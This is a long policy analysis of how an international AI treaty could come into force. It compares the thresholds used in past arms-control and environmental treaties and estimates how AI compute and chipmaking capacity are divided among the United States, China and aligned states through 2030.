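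Signatories froze the commission's budget in cash terms for 2026 and 2027, and The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that funding problems threaten the monitoring.

An AI agreement could likewise set up a secretariat, a register of chips and a team of trained inspectors before it took effect, but it would gain less from them than the test ban has from its own preparations. An earthquake sensor in one country can detect an explosion in another, even if the second country has not signed the treaty. A training run produces no comparable signal. Satellites can find large data centres but cannot show what the chips are doing, so an AI treaty would depend more heavily on inspections, which the test ban still lacks.

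### Ways around a missing state

During the talks, several governments proposed ways for the treaty to enter into force even if a required state did not ratify. The United States suggested a waiver conference, at which the states that had ratified could drop the remaining requirements after two years. But it wanted all five nuclear-weapon states to ratify before anyone could call the conference. Mexico called this "multi-hostage taking", while China said it discriminated against the five. Since China and the United States have not ratified, the American waiver would not have brought the treaty into force. Australia's version, as Johnson describes it, had no such condition, so it might have done so.

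The 1967 treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone let each state waive the conditions for entry into force for itself. Some delegations thought this would not suit the test ban, because its members had to build and pay for a shared monitoring system. The test ban's final text contains no such waiver. It provides only for regular conferences on speeding up ratification, which decide by consensus. The fourteenth met in September 2025 and urged the nine remaining required states to ratify.

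Provisional application is still possible. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states can apply a treaty before it enters into force if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states otherwise agree. Austria unsuccessfully proposed such a clause for the test ban. Johnson later suggested that ratifying states could hold a special conference, adopt a protocol and seek the General Assembly's endorsement. Ratifying states would take part unless they opted out, and signatories could opt in.

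The United States objected in 1996 that provisional application would lack full legal force, so inspectors could not enter a suspect state without its cooperation. Other delegations asked what would happen to a state that had ratified but voted against applying the treaty early. Under the Vienna Convention's wording, any of the nine missing states could also argue that other states need its agreement to apply the treaty early, because all nine took part in the negotiations.

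Even without these legal problems, provisional application would subject only willing states to inspection. Among nuclear-armed states, that would currently mean Britain and France, which nobody is accusing of testing. Johnson favours provisional application as a last resort, mainly to strengthen the norm against testing. An AI treaty could avoid some of the legal argument by authorising provisional application in its own text, but provisional application still could not bind an unwilling state.

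### Starting without France and China

The Non-Proliferation Treaty could take effect only after Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States, its three depositary governments, and any 40 other states had ratified it. It took effect on 5 March 1970. France and China, which already had nuclear weapons, did not join until 1992.

The absence of France and China from the Non-Proliferation Treaty did some harm, though it was limited. The treaty would have let both keep their weapons, because they had tested them before its 1967 cut-off. As members, they would have promised not to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons. China, which had made no such promise, is widely believed to have given Pakistan a bomb design and enriched uranium in the early 1980s. Membership might not have prevented the transfer, but it would have made it a clear breach of the treaty.

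Waiting for France and China to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty would probably have been worse than starting without them. The treaty could not have taken effect before 1992, and its members would have gone 22 years without binding commitments from one another. Johnson doubts that it would ever have taken effect if it had named every state with nuclear capabilities. It had 189 members by the end of 2008. India, Israel and Pakistan, which all now have nuclear weapons, never joined, and North Korea joined but later announced its withdrawal.

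The three states named in the Non-Proliferation Treaty were its main sponsors and wanted it to succeed, whereas the test ban named a country whose ambassador had just said it would not sign.

Starting a treaty early can also put pressure on states that have not joined. The Chemical Weapons Convention required ratification by any 65 states to enter into force. As its April 1997 start date approached, the Clinton administration warned the Senate that the United States would lose posts and influence if the convention began without it, and the Senate approved the convention. A president cannot make that argument for the test ban, because it cannot enter into force without the United States.

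This kind of pressure has limits. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons needed only 50 ratifications and took effect in January 2021, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) lists China, India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan as still opposed, along with Japan and South Korea, which rely on American nuclear protection. The nuclear-armed states evidently do not think they have much to lose by staying out, whereas states that had not joined the chemical weapons treaty when it took effect did have something to lose.

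### A list for AI

Negotiators could copy the test ban's method and name every state that has an AI cluster above a certain size on a certain date. Schwab, who studies whether the trigger mechanisms of arms agreements could transfer to AI, notes that AI development is geographically concentrated but hard to inspect physically. This concentration would keep the list short if the size threshold were high. The list would still be hard to compile, because clusters are difficult to inspect and no body publishes an official table of them, as the IAEA does for reactors. A list based on location would also include countries that only host American or Chinese companies' data centres, and would give each of them a veto.

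A list of states with large computing clusters would go out of date much faster than a list of states with nuclear reactors. If a state built a large cluster a year after signature, it would not be on the list, and the treaty could take effect without it. Negotiators could let members add such a state to the list, but the state could then block the treaty from taking effect by refusing to join.

Any sensible size threshold would include China, and some draft AI agreements already require both China and the United States to join. But naming China would let its government demand concessions on chips, trade or Taiwan in return for ratifying, or keep the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying. Other states might wait for China, as India does with the test ban. That treaty has gone thirty years without inspections, which has been tolerable because countries mostly stopped testing anyway. AI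 companies are still developing frontier models, so even a two-year delay could defeat the purpose of a slowdown.

The case for naming China depends on what the other states would do without it. If the United States would never restrain its own developers while Chinese ones carried on, China has a veto whatever the treaty says. Naming China would then change little, and it would let the United States ratify first without being bound until China ratified too. China would also have more reason to help draft terms it could accept. In the test ban talks, it secured the requirement for 30 votes to authorise an inspection, then signed the treaty and stopped testing. Starting without China would make sense for a treaty on safety standards, which would benefit its members even if China stayed out. But a treaty to halt development without China could resemble the 2017 nuclear ban, which has many members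 but few of the states that matter.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a weaker precedent for leaving China out of an AI agreement than it first appears. The treaty's non-nuclear members mostly wanted assurance about their neighbours. France and China already had nuclear weapons, so delaying the treaty until they joined would not have protected anyone. An AI agreement differs because a major non-member could overtake the members while they restrained their own development.

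It therefore seems reasonable to accept a Chinese veto over a halt or a tight limit on training, provided that the list of named states is very short and the veto covers only limits that members would refuse to accept without China. Reporting, inspections and safety standards could begin earlier, after any ten or twenty states ratify. The treaty could also let the states that had ratified vote after six months to apply the limits without a missing state. That would weaken the assurance given to the United States, so each state would need the right to opt out of the result. If the United States opted out, the limits would still not cover the country with the most AI compute.

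## How much of the world's AI compute US-aligned states hold

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that about 72% of the AI compute acquired worldwide since 2022 ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, and the remaining 18% in all other countries. The American share is growing. The United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. With the stock growing about 2.5-fold a year, those six months would account for 37% of everything acquired since 2022. So if the 72% figure runs to mid-2026, the American share at the end of 2025 must have been a little under 70%.

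### Following chips through customs

Companies in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so Taiwanese export records cover most of these chips' first shipments abroad. Epoch AI combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production, because chips that China makes for itself may never cross a border.

Customs records have gaps. Chips often go to one country to be built into servers and then on to another. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At $34,000 each, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 94,000 H100s. That is only half a percent of the world's frontier chips, so one error of this size would barely change a national share, but several could decide whether a treaty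 met its threshold.

China's share also depends on whether one counts chips or computing power. It has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the compute, so the average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. One explanation is export controls and China's reliance on weaker chip models.

Some of those chips are weak only at arithmetic. Nvidia's H20, designed to comply with American export limits, does about 15% as much arithmetic as an H100 but moves data in and out of memory slightly faster. Memory speed matters a lot for running a finished model, so China's share of the world's capacity to run AI agents may be higher than 10%.

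### Counting by owner, or by cluster

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* starts from sales instead of shipments. For Nvidia, the largest seller, the researchers use reported quarterly AI chip revenue and estimated prices to estimate how many chips of each type the company sold. They check the result against Nvidia's statement that it had shipped four million Hopper chips and three million newer Blackwell chips by October 2025. They then assign the chips to buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Because many of these inputs are uncertain, they repeat the calculation with different plausible values and publish the median.

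Epoch AI reports that, by this method, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned about 5%. The remaining 24% includes chips owned by other American companies, such as SpaceX and the cloud provider CoreWeave, so American owners held more than 71% in total.

The ownership data would need work before a treaty could use them. Epoch AI assigns ownership without strict legal or financial criteria, and it credits some data centres to a single company even though outside investors co-own them. It also generally counts a chip when the seller books the revenue, which can be months before anyone switches the chip on.

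*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) uses an older method, listing large computing clusters one by one. According to Epoch AI, the United States had about three-quarters of the listed clusters' computing power in May 2025, and China had 15%. Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in scientific supercomputing, had marginal shares.

The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses the same data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. The list also leaves out many American clusters, so it can undercount China's compute and still give China a higher share than the other methods do. For example, suppose the United States has 80 units of compute, China 10 and everyone else 10. A survey that covers 40% of the Chinese units and 25% of all the others would show shares of about 75% for the United States and 15% for China.

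| Measure | United States | China | Everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location of compute acquired since 2022 (October 2026) | 72% | 10% | 18% |
| Owners of compute (end of 2025) | At least 71% | 5% | Up to 24% |
| Location of known clusters (May 2025) | 75% | 15% | 10% |

The US figures in the first two rows agree partly by coincidence. The first row counts chips by location and the second by owner, so a chip that Microsoft owns in Ireland counts as American only in the second row, and a foreign company's chip in Texas only in the first. The Chinese figures differ partly because the ownership data exclude smuggled chips. If these make up a third of the compute in China, which is Epoch AI's median estimate, including them would raise the Chinese share from 5% to about 7.5%.

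Estimates of the American lead vary for the same reasons. The table implies a ratio of about five to one by clusters, seven to one by customs records and at least fourteen to one by ownership. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) uses nine to one.

The customs estimate is the best starting point for an agreement that makes states responsible for the data centres in their territory, because it is recent and covers the whole world. The cluster list is out of date. At current growth rates, about three-quarters of today's compute is newer than the list. The ownership data are more useful for an agreement that works through companies, since five companies control most of the world's chips.

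### What Pax Silica signatories have agreed to

Any coalition that includes the United States holds more than 70% of the world's AI compute. How much its partners add depends on which states count as partners. The most convenient list is the membership of Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on securing AI supply chains. Socialist Voice's *Pax Silica* (2026) names the seven states that signed in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By mid-2026 there were 24 signatories, counting the European Union as one. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) reports that the United States announced further initiatives that June to expand the project. Taiwan needs separate treatment because most governments do not recognise it as a state, although its factories supply nearly everyone else on the list.

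Pax Silica is a political declaration about supply-chain cooperation and sets no limits on what its signatories' AI developers may do. In November 2026 ten states signed a follow-up, the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, lists the signatories as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. The new declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Even so, it has fewer than half as many signatories as Pax Silica.

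None of the six states that signed the Paris Call a week earlier is among the ten. This is a reason not to treat a commitment to safety rules as evidence of a commitment to technology controls, or the reverse, though it doesn't prove that the ten reject safety rules or that the six reject technology controls.

The two aims can even conflict. States join a supply-chain group partly to get chips and data centres, which an agreement on frontier AI might ration. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, argue that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. A government that accepts this argument has a reason to join the United States in building faster, and might see a limit on training as a threat to that effort.

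A government's legal authority over its compute may also be weaker than the share suggests. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) compares where AI companies have their headquarters with where they operate. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam hosts four. Liu and Turobov caution that neither headquarters nor operations in a country establish government control.

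The sums below therefore measure how much compute an agreement could cover if these states accepted it. No binding international limit currently applies to any of this compute.

### Adding up the coalition

The United States has 72% of the world's AI compute. Adding every other country except China would bring the total to 90%, so any coalition of the United States and aligned states would hold between 72% and 90%.

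| Portion of the other countries' 18% that joins the United States | Coalition's share of world compute |
| --- | --- |
| None | 72% |
| One quarter | 76.5% |
| Half | 81% |
| Three quarters | 85.5% |
| All | 90% |

If America's treaty allies in Europe, Asia and the Pacific held half of the compute outside the two leading countries, they and the United States would together hold 81% of the world's total. If partners in the Gulf and the rest of Asia, such as the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Singapore and India, held another quarter of that compute, the combined share would reach 85.5%. These fractions are illustrative, but the true combined share can't be far from these results, because an error of a quarter of the compute outside the two leading countries would change it by only 4.5 points.

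The partners add nine percentage points to the coalition's share of the world's AI compute, bringing it to 81%, but they matter more because they limit where companies could move their computing. If only the United States accepted limits, its companies could move their next projects to an allied country with good power supplies and no limits of its own. Including the partners removes many of those options.

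American law could reach some of this compute even if no partner signed the agreement. Richardson and colleagues found that American companies operate 48%, by investment value, of the data-centre projects they compiled outside the United States. If the same fraction applied to all compute outside the United States and China, the United States would have some authority over another 8.6% of the world total, bringing its share to about 81% when added to the 72% on its own soil. This estimate is rough because the 48% includes planned projects and investment value is an imperfect measure of chips. The host countries would also have a claim to these data centres, so adding both sides' shares to a treaty's total would count the same chips twice.

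The coalition would hold between 75% and 85% of the world's AI compute according to the cluster survey, and between 71% and 95% according to the ownership data. The lower bound is high in both cases, and the main uncertainty is how much of the world's compute is Chinese.

### Which treaty rules the United States and China could block

Under the share rules of earlier treaties, these figures give the United States a decisive position.

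| Share of compute that must ratify | Can the United States meet it alone? | Can the others meet it without the United States? | Can the others meet it without China? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40%, as for shipping tonnage in the Hong Kong Convention | Yes | No | Yes |
| 55%, as for emissions in Kyoto and Paris | Yes | No | Yes |
| Two-thirds, as in Montreal | Yes | No | Yes |
| 80% | No | No | Yes |
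| 90%, as in the Information Technology Agreement | No | No | Only if every other country ratifies |

If an agreement took effect only once its members held a set share of the world's AI compute, the United States could block it at any threshold above 28%, because all other states together hold only that much. No earlier treaty gave one state so much power through this kind of threshold. The United States had 36% of the emissions counted toward the Kyoto Protocol's threshold, and the protocol took effect without it. A compute threshold above 28% would in practice require the United States to join, just as if the treaty named it.

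The Montreal Protocol's two-thirds rule assured early members that other large consumers would be bound too. A two-thirds rule for compute would also fail to give the United States that assurance, because the United States would satisfy it alone. Montreal's other condition, eleven ratifications, would add little, since ten states without large data centres could join the United States and bring the treaty into force.

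The threshold would have to exceed 72% for the United States to need any partners with compute. It could go as high as 90% without giving China a veto, but a threshold near the top of that range would let small holders of compute block the treaty if China refused to join. Only 90 points would then be available, so under an 85% rule any state or group with more than five points could block it. Under a 75% rule, blocking it would take more than 15 points, which no country apart from the United States is likely to have. A threshold near 75% would still require the United States to bring in partners that together hold about three points.

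If the treaty uses the customs estimate, China would have a veto only under a rule requiring participants to hold more than 90% of the world's AI compute. That threshold is 95% using the ownership data, 85% using the cluster survey, and 82% using a simple count of chips. An 87% rule would therefore give China a veto if compute were measured by the cluster survey or the chip count, but not by the other two methods. The Chinese and American governments would each know which method favored them before negotiators chose one.

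Negotiators who wanted China in the agreement from the start could set the threshold at 91% or higher. But any group of small countries with more than 9% of compute could then block the treaty too, and a million untraced chips, about 5% of the world's total, would be enough to put the count in dispute. It would be simpler to name the United States and China as required parties. Their ratifications alone would cover about 82% of compute.

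National shares are also a poor guide to how much compute a single developer can use. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. The five American owners compete with one another, and they rent out chips or use them for advertising and search as well as for training. Chinese companies compete too, but if their government could make them combine their chips, the resulting project would be larger than a 10% share implies. A rule based on national shares will not account for this possibility if it treats the two countries' compute alike.

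### What could change the shares by 2030

If the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the chips installed today will make up less than 3% of the total in 2030, four years from now. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that growth has averaged 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and at that rate they will make up less than 1%. The shares in 2030 will therefore depend almost entirely on who gets the chips made between now and then.

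According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which makes AI chips for Google, shipped chips equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much compute as in the second quarter. That quarter's shipments roughly equaled all the compute in China at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips.

If the United States kept taking 78% of new AI compute, its share of the world's total would rise from 72% to about 76% in one year and 77% in two, then level off just below 78%. All other countries together would hold about 23% in 2028, so the United States could block a treaty signed that year if the treaty required members to hold more than that share before it took effect.

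Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, models how American policy might change this course. It compares compute installed in the United States with all compute available to Chinese companies. In one scenario, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American compute through the large American cloud providers. The American lead peaks at seven to one in 2027, then falls by 2030 to five to one, or to three to one if China also makes many more of its own chips. In the other scenario, the United States enforces strict controls on chips and remote access, and the lead reaches twelve to one in 2027. By 2030 it is seventeen to one if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly and five to one if it grows fast.

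These ratios can be turned into rough shares by assuming that all other countries keep 18% of the total.

| Policy and Chinese chipmaking | American lead in 2030 | American share | Chinese share | China could block a rule above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deal, fast growth | 3 to 1 | 61.5% | 20.5% | 79.5% |
| Deal, slow growth | 5 to 1 | 68% | 14% | 86% |
| Strict controls, fast growth | 5 to 1 | 68% | 14% | 86% |
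| Strict controls, slow growth | 17 to 1 | 77% | 5% | 95% |

The Chinese shares are too high for a treaty that counts compute by location, because Rhodium Group includes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Still, the range is wide. In the first row, the United States could no longer pass a two-thirds test alone, and all countries except China would together hold less than 80% of the world's compute. In that case, a treaty with an 85% rule based on 2026 shares would give China an unintended veto.

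The second and third rows give the same result, so strict American controls might only offset fast Chinese chipmaking. Rhodium Group expects a muddled path between its two scenarios.

American policy was moving towards strict controls at the end of 2026. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule that stops Chinese developers from renting American compute in overseas data centres, which had generally been legal. The rule also requires licences for exports to five countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, from which chips are likely to be diverted. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) expect more legislation and no return to the earlier policy.

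Direct chip sales could still reverse this. Before the November rule, the American think tank IFP calculated that the proposed sales of Nvidia's H200 would give Chinese laboratories about four times as much compute as China could make that year. Exporters had to certify that the sales would not leave American customers with fewer chips, but the government had not said how to judge this. If sales like these raised China's share of new compute to 20% for one year, its share of the world's stock would rise from 10% to 16%, and it could then block any rule requiring more than 84% of that stock.

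Data centres in the Gulf would change how compute is divided within the coalition more than they would change its total. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. A one-gigawatt site could therefore run about 700,000 H100s, or about 3.5% of the world's frontier chips today, and newer chips do more with the same power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the largest cluster of 2030 will need nine gigawatts, so a country with plenty of energy and money could acquire a significant share of the world's compute by hosting one or two sites. War could slow this down. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, at the mouth of the Gulf, might delay data centres and disrupt the region's investment in AI.

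The United Arab Emirates and Qatar are US-aligned by the definition used here, so moving a project from Virginia to Abu Dhabi leaves the coalition's share unchanged. But the move shifts some bargaining power to the Gulf. If the Gulf states came to hold 10% of the world's compute while China kept its 10% and stayed out, the remaining countries would have 80%, and an 85% rule could not be met without the Gulf. Counting chips by owner rather than location would credit those in American-owned data centres to the United States. Gulf governments would have little reason to accept this, since they supply the land and power and their police would have to let the inspectors in.

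## How much of AI chipmaking US-aligned states control

Nearly all the AI compute that will exist in 2030 has yet to be made, so control of chipmaking could matter more to an agreement than the location of today's chips. US-aligned states and Taiwan lead at every stage of production, though their lead over China is much larger at some stages than others.

### From design to packaging

A company uses specialised software to design an AI chip. A factory uses lithography machines to print the design onto silicon wafers, then cuts the wafers into processor dies. A memory maker stacks memory dies into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor. A packaging plant joins the processor dies and HBM.

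| Stage | Leading firms | Their position | Best Chinese alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD (US) | Nvidia alone: over 60% of AI compute | Huawei |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US), Siemens EDA (German-owned) | Roughly three-quarters of sales | Empyrean |
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | All commercial extreme ultraviolet machines | A prototype; a few older-type machines a year |
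| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | 75% of contract chipmaking; almost all leading AI chips | SMIC, 5% of contract chipmaking |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | 50%, 33% and 18% | CXMT |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Nearly all leading AI chips | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian |

The figure for Nvidia's share comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast at 8-bit arithmetic as Nvidia's 2022 chip, the H100. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the Ascend 950 at 4-bit arithmetic, which newer chips are optimised for.

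China is furthest behind in lithography. It has begun producing its own deep ultraviolet machines, an older type than ASML's best, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts output at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. It also reports that Chinese toolmakers outsell the American company KLA in etching and deposition equipment, but this is weak evidence of parity because KLA mainly sells inspection equipment.

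TSMC's share of contract chipmaking rose from 71% to 75% in the five quarters to the third quarter of 2026, according to the market research firm Counterpoint Research. IDC analyst Zeng (2026) expects TSMC to have 44% of a broader market that also includes companies making their own chips. Neither figure is a good measure of AI chipmaking, because both include phone and car chips. A treaty that counted "chip production" would therefore have to specify which chips.

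SMIC's best process fits about half as many transistors per square millimetre as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. Based on a teardown of a Huawei phone, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concludes that the SMIC process works for phone chips but would yield too few working AI chips. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. If 70% of 137 mm² phone dies work, 35% of 400 mm² dies would, and only 18% of 665 mm² dies. Huawei has cut its AI dies from about 665 mm² to 400 mm², which may make production feasible but gives each die less room for circuits.

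According to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), South Korean companies had 83% of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) market in the second quarter of 2026. China's CXMT had no visible share of it, although its share of all working memory (DRAM) rose from 4% to 10% in a year. China is strongest in packaging. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, calls it a leader in assembling, testing and packaging chips, but joining a large processor to HBM is harder than ordinary packaging.

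### What Huawei can make

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, so its output indicates what China could make if nobody sold it finished chips. A 2026 study by Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips this year, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. In computing power, Huawei's output would be below 4% of Nvidia's, and no higher than 6% at the extremes of the study's margins of error.

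Memory limits Huawei's chip production more than anything else, so the study estimates how many chips each source of memory can support. It then uses the chips' specifications to convert those numbers roughly into H100-equivalents.

| Source of memory, 2026 | Huawei chips | Approximate H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled by 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
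| Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls took effect at the end of 2024. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output would be about 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026. By 2028 it would reach about 1 million H100-equivalents a year, or 1% of Nvidia's nearly 100 million.

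This forecast rests on several assumptions:

- CXMT devotes 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.
- Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. It also gets all the output of a smaller maker, XMC, which produces a tenth as much.
- A finished chip appears five months after work on its memory begins.
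- Nvidia gets 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44% in the next two years.

The 2026 estimate is a quarter of what it would otherwise be because it counts CXMT's capacity as a year-end figure and includes the five-month delay.

The 1% figure also covers only chips with HBM. Adding the 750,000 chips with slower memory would raise Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese memory to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of Nvidia's. The chips with slower memory are better suited to processing a prompt than to generating the answer. But an agreement that stopped all foreign memory from reaching Huawei would still leave the company with more than half of its output this year.

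More memory would not close the compute gap between Huawei and Nvidia. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and its chips do 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte, so it produces nearly 200 times as much compute. By 2028, the memory gap shrinks to 11 times, but the gap in arithmetic per gigabyte grows to nine times, so Nvidia still produces about 100 times as much compute.

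Epoch AI also tested scenarios more favourable to Huawei. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply in 2028, which would cost over $40 billion, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's. If China expanded HBM production 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, Huawei might make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12–18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

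In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire reached similar figures by a simpler method, multiplying the assumed number of chips by the specifications in each company's published plans. Huawei's output falls to 1% of Nvidia's by 2027 under his middle assumptions, and to 2% under his most generous ones.

### The case for a faster catch-up

Forecasters have underestimated Huawei before. McGuire's generous case assumed that it would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, and Epoch AI now thinks it made about that many. However, TSMC had unknowingly made nearly three million processor dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, and Huawei had a large stockpile of Korean memory. Its 2025 output therefore reflects its ability to obtain foreign parts as much as China's ability to make its own.

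The growth of China's memory industry is better evidence. CXMT has more than doubled its DRAM market share in a year. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that CXMT has begun mass production on a new generation of memory technology and that Huawei has moved its next AI chip forward nine months, to early 2027. An academic quoted in an article republished by the Office of Senator Banks (2026) expects state investment, rules that favour domestic suppliers and orders from companies such as Apple to reinforce one another. In *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*, Tom's Hardware expects volume production of HBM3, the type of memory in the H100, in 2026 or 2027.

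So far Chinese companies have found HBM harder to make than ordinary memory. CXMT meant to launch HBM3 in the first half of 2026 but had not placed orders for mass production, according to Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026) reports that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late November 2026. Epoch AI's estimate for Chinese HBM this year may therefore be too high. Huawei is shipping its own HBM without naming the source, so it might have a Chinese supplier that outsiders have missed or be using smuggled parts.

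Huawei can also make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. It plans systems of 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack connects 72. From 2030 it intends to stack layers of AI circuits, which would raise density without better lithography. It is less certain whether developers can train models on such systems. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips.

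A Chinese extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine would matter most in the long run. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not made working chips. The government's target for working chips is 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic, according to Asia Times. South Korean experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable machine within a decade. ASML needed nearly twenty years to go from its first prototype to commercial chips. China may be quicker because it knows the method works and has hired former ASML engineers, but even success in 2028 would probably add little to chip output before 2030.

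It is therefore plausible that China will become self-sufficient in AI chips sooner, but the case for it matching Nvidia sooner is weak. If CXMT reached its 2028 capacity a year early, Huawei might make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2027, still only a few per cent of Nvidia's output. But Huawei already makes enough chips in a year for a frontier project, and an outsider does not need to match Nvidia to threaten an agreement.

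Huawei's sales in 2027 should help settle which forecast is right. About 750,000 of its 2026 chips have HBM, and most of that memory came from abroad. If Huawei sells many more such chips in 2027, after the stockpile has gone, either Chinese memory is ahead of schedule or smuggling has grown, and taking the chips apart would show which. CXMT's HBM capacity at the end of 2027 would be another test, since Epoch AI assumes 55,000 wafers a month in its forecast. A chip on sale that was printed by a Chinese extreme ultraviolet machine would be better evidence of progress in lithography than prototypes and announcements, which have been poor guides. One of the South Korean experts noted that China announced an older type of lithography machine years ago, and he had not yet heard of a factory using it in mass production.

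### Why one complete stage can be enough

A coalition's share of installed compute is the sum of its members' shares, but chip output is limited by the scarcest input because every chip needs all of them. If outsiders have enough processor dies for 100 chips, packaging for 80 and memory for 10, they can make only 10 chips. Doubling their memory supply would double their output, but extra dies would not increase it. This weakest-link rule helps the coalition because a shortage of any one input is enough to limit outsiders' production.

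A coalition can stop outsiders from making chips by controlling a single necessary input, but only if it includes every significant supplier of that input. Nvidia gets 52% of the world's HBM, 73 times as much as Huawei gets from Chinese makers, so Huawei's domestic supply is about 0.7% of the world total. Micron, the smallest of the three leading suppliers, has 18%. If South Korea joined and the United States did not, Micron alone could sell Huawei roughly 25 times as much HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese makers.

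The smallest coalition that could deny outsiders leading chips is therefore probably the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Each has a near-veto, though some would take longer to matter than others. If Taiwan stayed out, outsiders could order finished chips from TSMC. If South Korea stayed out, they could buy the input that China lacks most. If the Netherlands stayed out, they could equip new factories, but that would take years. The United States supplies design software and much of the equipment in every advanced factory. Japan matters because its companies can often replace American ones. For example, American controls cover the machines that Lam Research sells for etching vertical connections through memory chips, but not similar machines from Tokyo Electron.

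Four of the five are US-aligned states, and Taiwan depends on American support for its defence, so the coalition looks easy to assemble, though it would be harder if the agreement also restrained American companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon bought nearly all the world's HBM in the second half of 2025. South Korea and Taiwan could in principle slow American AI development by limiting sales, but they are unlikely to try without American consent.

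Refusing to sell to outsiders currently costs a memory maker very little, because all three leading suppliers have effectively sold out and other customers would buy whatever outsiders could not. A general limit on AI chips would cost memory makers far more. The four American designers spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025, and by the end of the year about two-thirds of their spending went on memory. South Korea might want compensation before giving up sales on that scale, as poor countries did under the Montreal Protocol.

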